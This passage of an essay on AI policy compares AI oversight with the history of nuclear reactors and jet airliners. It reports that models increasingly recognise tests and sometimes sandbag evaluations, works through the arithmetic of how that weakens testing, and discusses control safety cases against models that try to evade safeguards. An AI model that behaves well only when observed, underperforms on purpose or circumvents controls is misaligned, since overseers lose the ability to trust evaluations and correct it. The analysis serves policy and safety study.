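Those people would start with less information than the AEC had. The AEC ran laboratories and paid for much of the research on its own reactors, while private companies dominate AI. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars, too much for most independent researchers to repeat, and note that companies have more capable systems internally than they offer the public. But the missing accident record does not cause this lack of information. Officials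 closely watched Lockheed's own tests of the Electra, and a law could give regulators similar access to AI developers. Public research does not guarantee candour either, since the AEC kept the semiscale results quiet for months.

### A system that can recognise a test

An AI system may behave differently because someone is testing it, a rejoinder with no real counterpart in the older industries. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often than before. In experiments, some have also underperformed during evaluations, which researchers call sandbagging.

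A simple example shows how much this matters. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 per cent of real tasks. If it behaves the same way in tests, the chance of 300 clean tests in a row is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5 per cent

so 300 clean tests would be good evidence that the true rate is below 1 per cent. Now suppose the model recognises 95 per cent of the tests and behaves well in all of those. It misbehaves in only 0.05 per cent of tests, and the chance of 300 clean ones becomes

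0.9995³⁰⁰ ≈ 86 per cent

The testers would need about 6,000 clean tests to have the same assurance as before. They would also need to know how often the model recognises a test, which they usually do not know.

Tests on the Comet's nose section also gave misleading results, but the cause was ordinary stretching of the metal, and testing a fresh cabin solved the problem. That solution isn't available for a model that can recognise tests, because a fresh copy could recognise them too. The bias could also get worse as models become more capable, when testers most need reliable results.

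How much this weakens a developer's safety argument depends on the kind of argument. Stelling and colleagues list three that are typical for frontier AI: that the model cannot do serious harm (inability), that it is unlikely to try (alignment), and that safeguards would stop it even if it could (control). A model that hides its abilities or behaves well only under observation undermines the first two arguments directly. It affects the control argument less, because the developer can assume that the model will misbehave, much as reactor designers assumed that the pipe had already broken.

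Yet a capable model, unlike a broken pipe in a reactor, might look for a way around its safeguards, so the developer has to test them against deliberate evasion as well as faults. Stelling and colleagues say that managing AI risk is different partly because advanced abilities could undermine the risk management itself. Control is the most promising of the old ideas to carry over, but the history of reactors and jets does not show that it will work against a system that is trying to defeat it.

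### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues, who make no policy recommendations, say governments face an "evidence dilemma" because AI changes quickly and evidence about its risks is slow to appear. A government that acts early may entrench rules that do not work or do harm, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious dangers.

Casper and colleagues worry more about waiting. They argue that requiring too much proof leads governments to neglect some risks systematically, and that "evidence-based" arguments helped delay action on tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985. The comparison with AI is imperfect because industry already had a good deal of evidence to dispute by those dates, while some AI risks have very little evidence behind them. Their main proposal, that regulation should first aim to find and study risks, fits those AI risks better. They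 set out 15 goals for doing so.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) takes a broader view of evidence, counting predictions grounded in technical methods and comparisons with historical cases as well as observed harms. On that view, a government without an accident record still has evidence to use, as Teller's committee did.

The history of reactors shows both sides of the dilemma. The AEC waited too long to limit reactor size. But early rules can also persist, and the 1974 limit on cladding oxidation is still in force, although the NRC proposed a replacement in 2014.

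Staged approval is a middle course between acting and waiting, because each limited permission can produce evidence for the next decision. It works only if someone collects the evidence and can still change course. A government can ground an airliner, as Britain did with the Comet, and a company can cut off access to a model that runs on its own computers. But some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers needed to run a copy, and Bengio and colleagues point out that nobody can recall a model after that. A regulator could therefore act on the test results for such a model only before its release.
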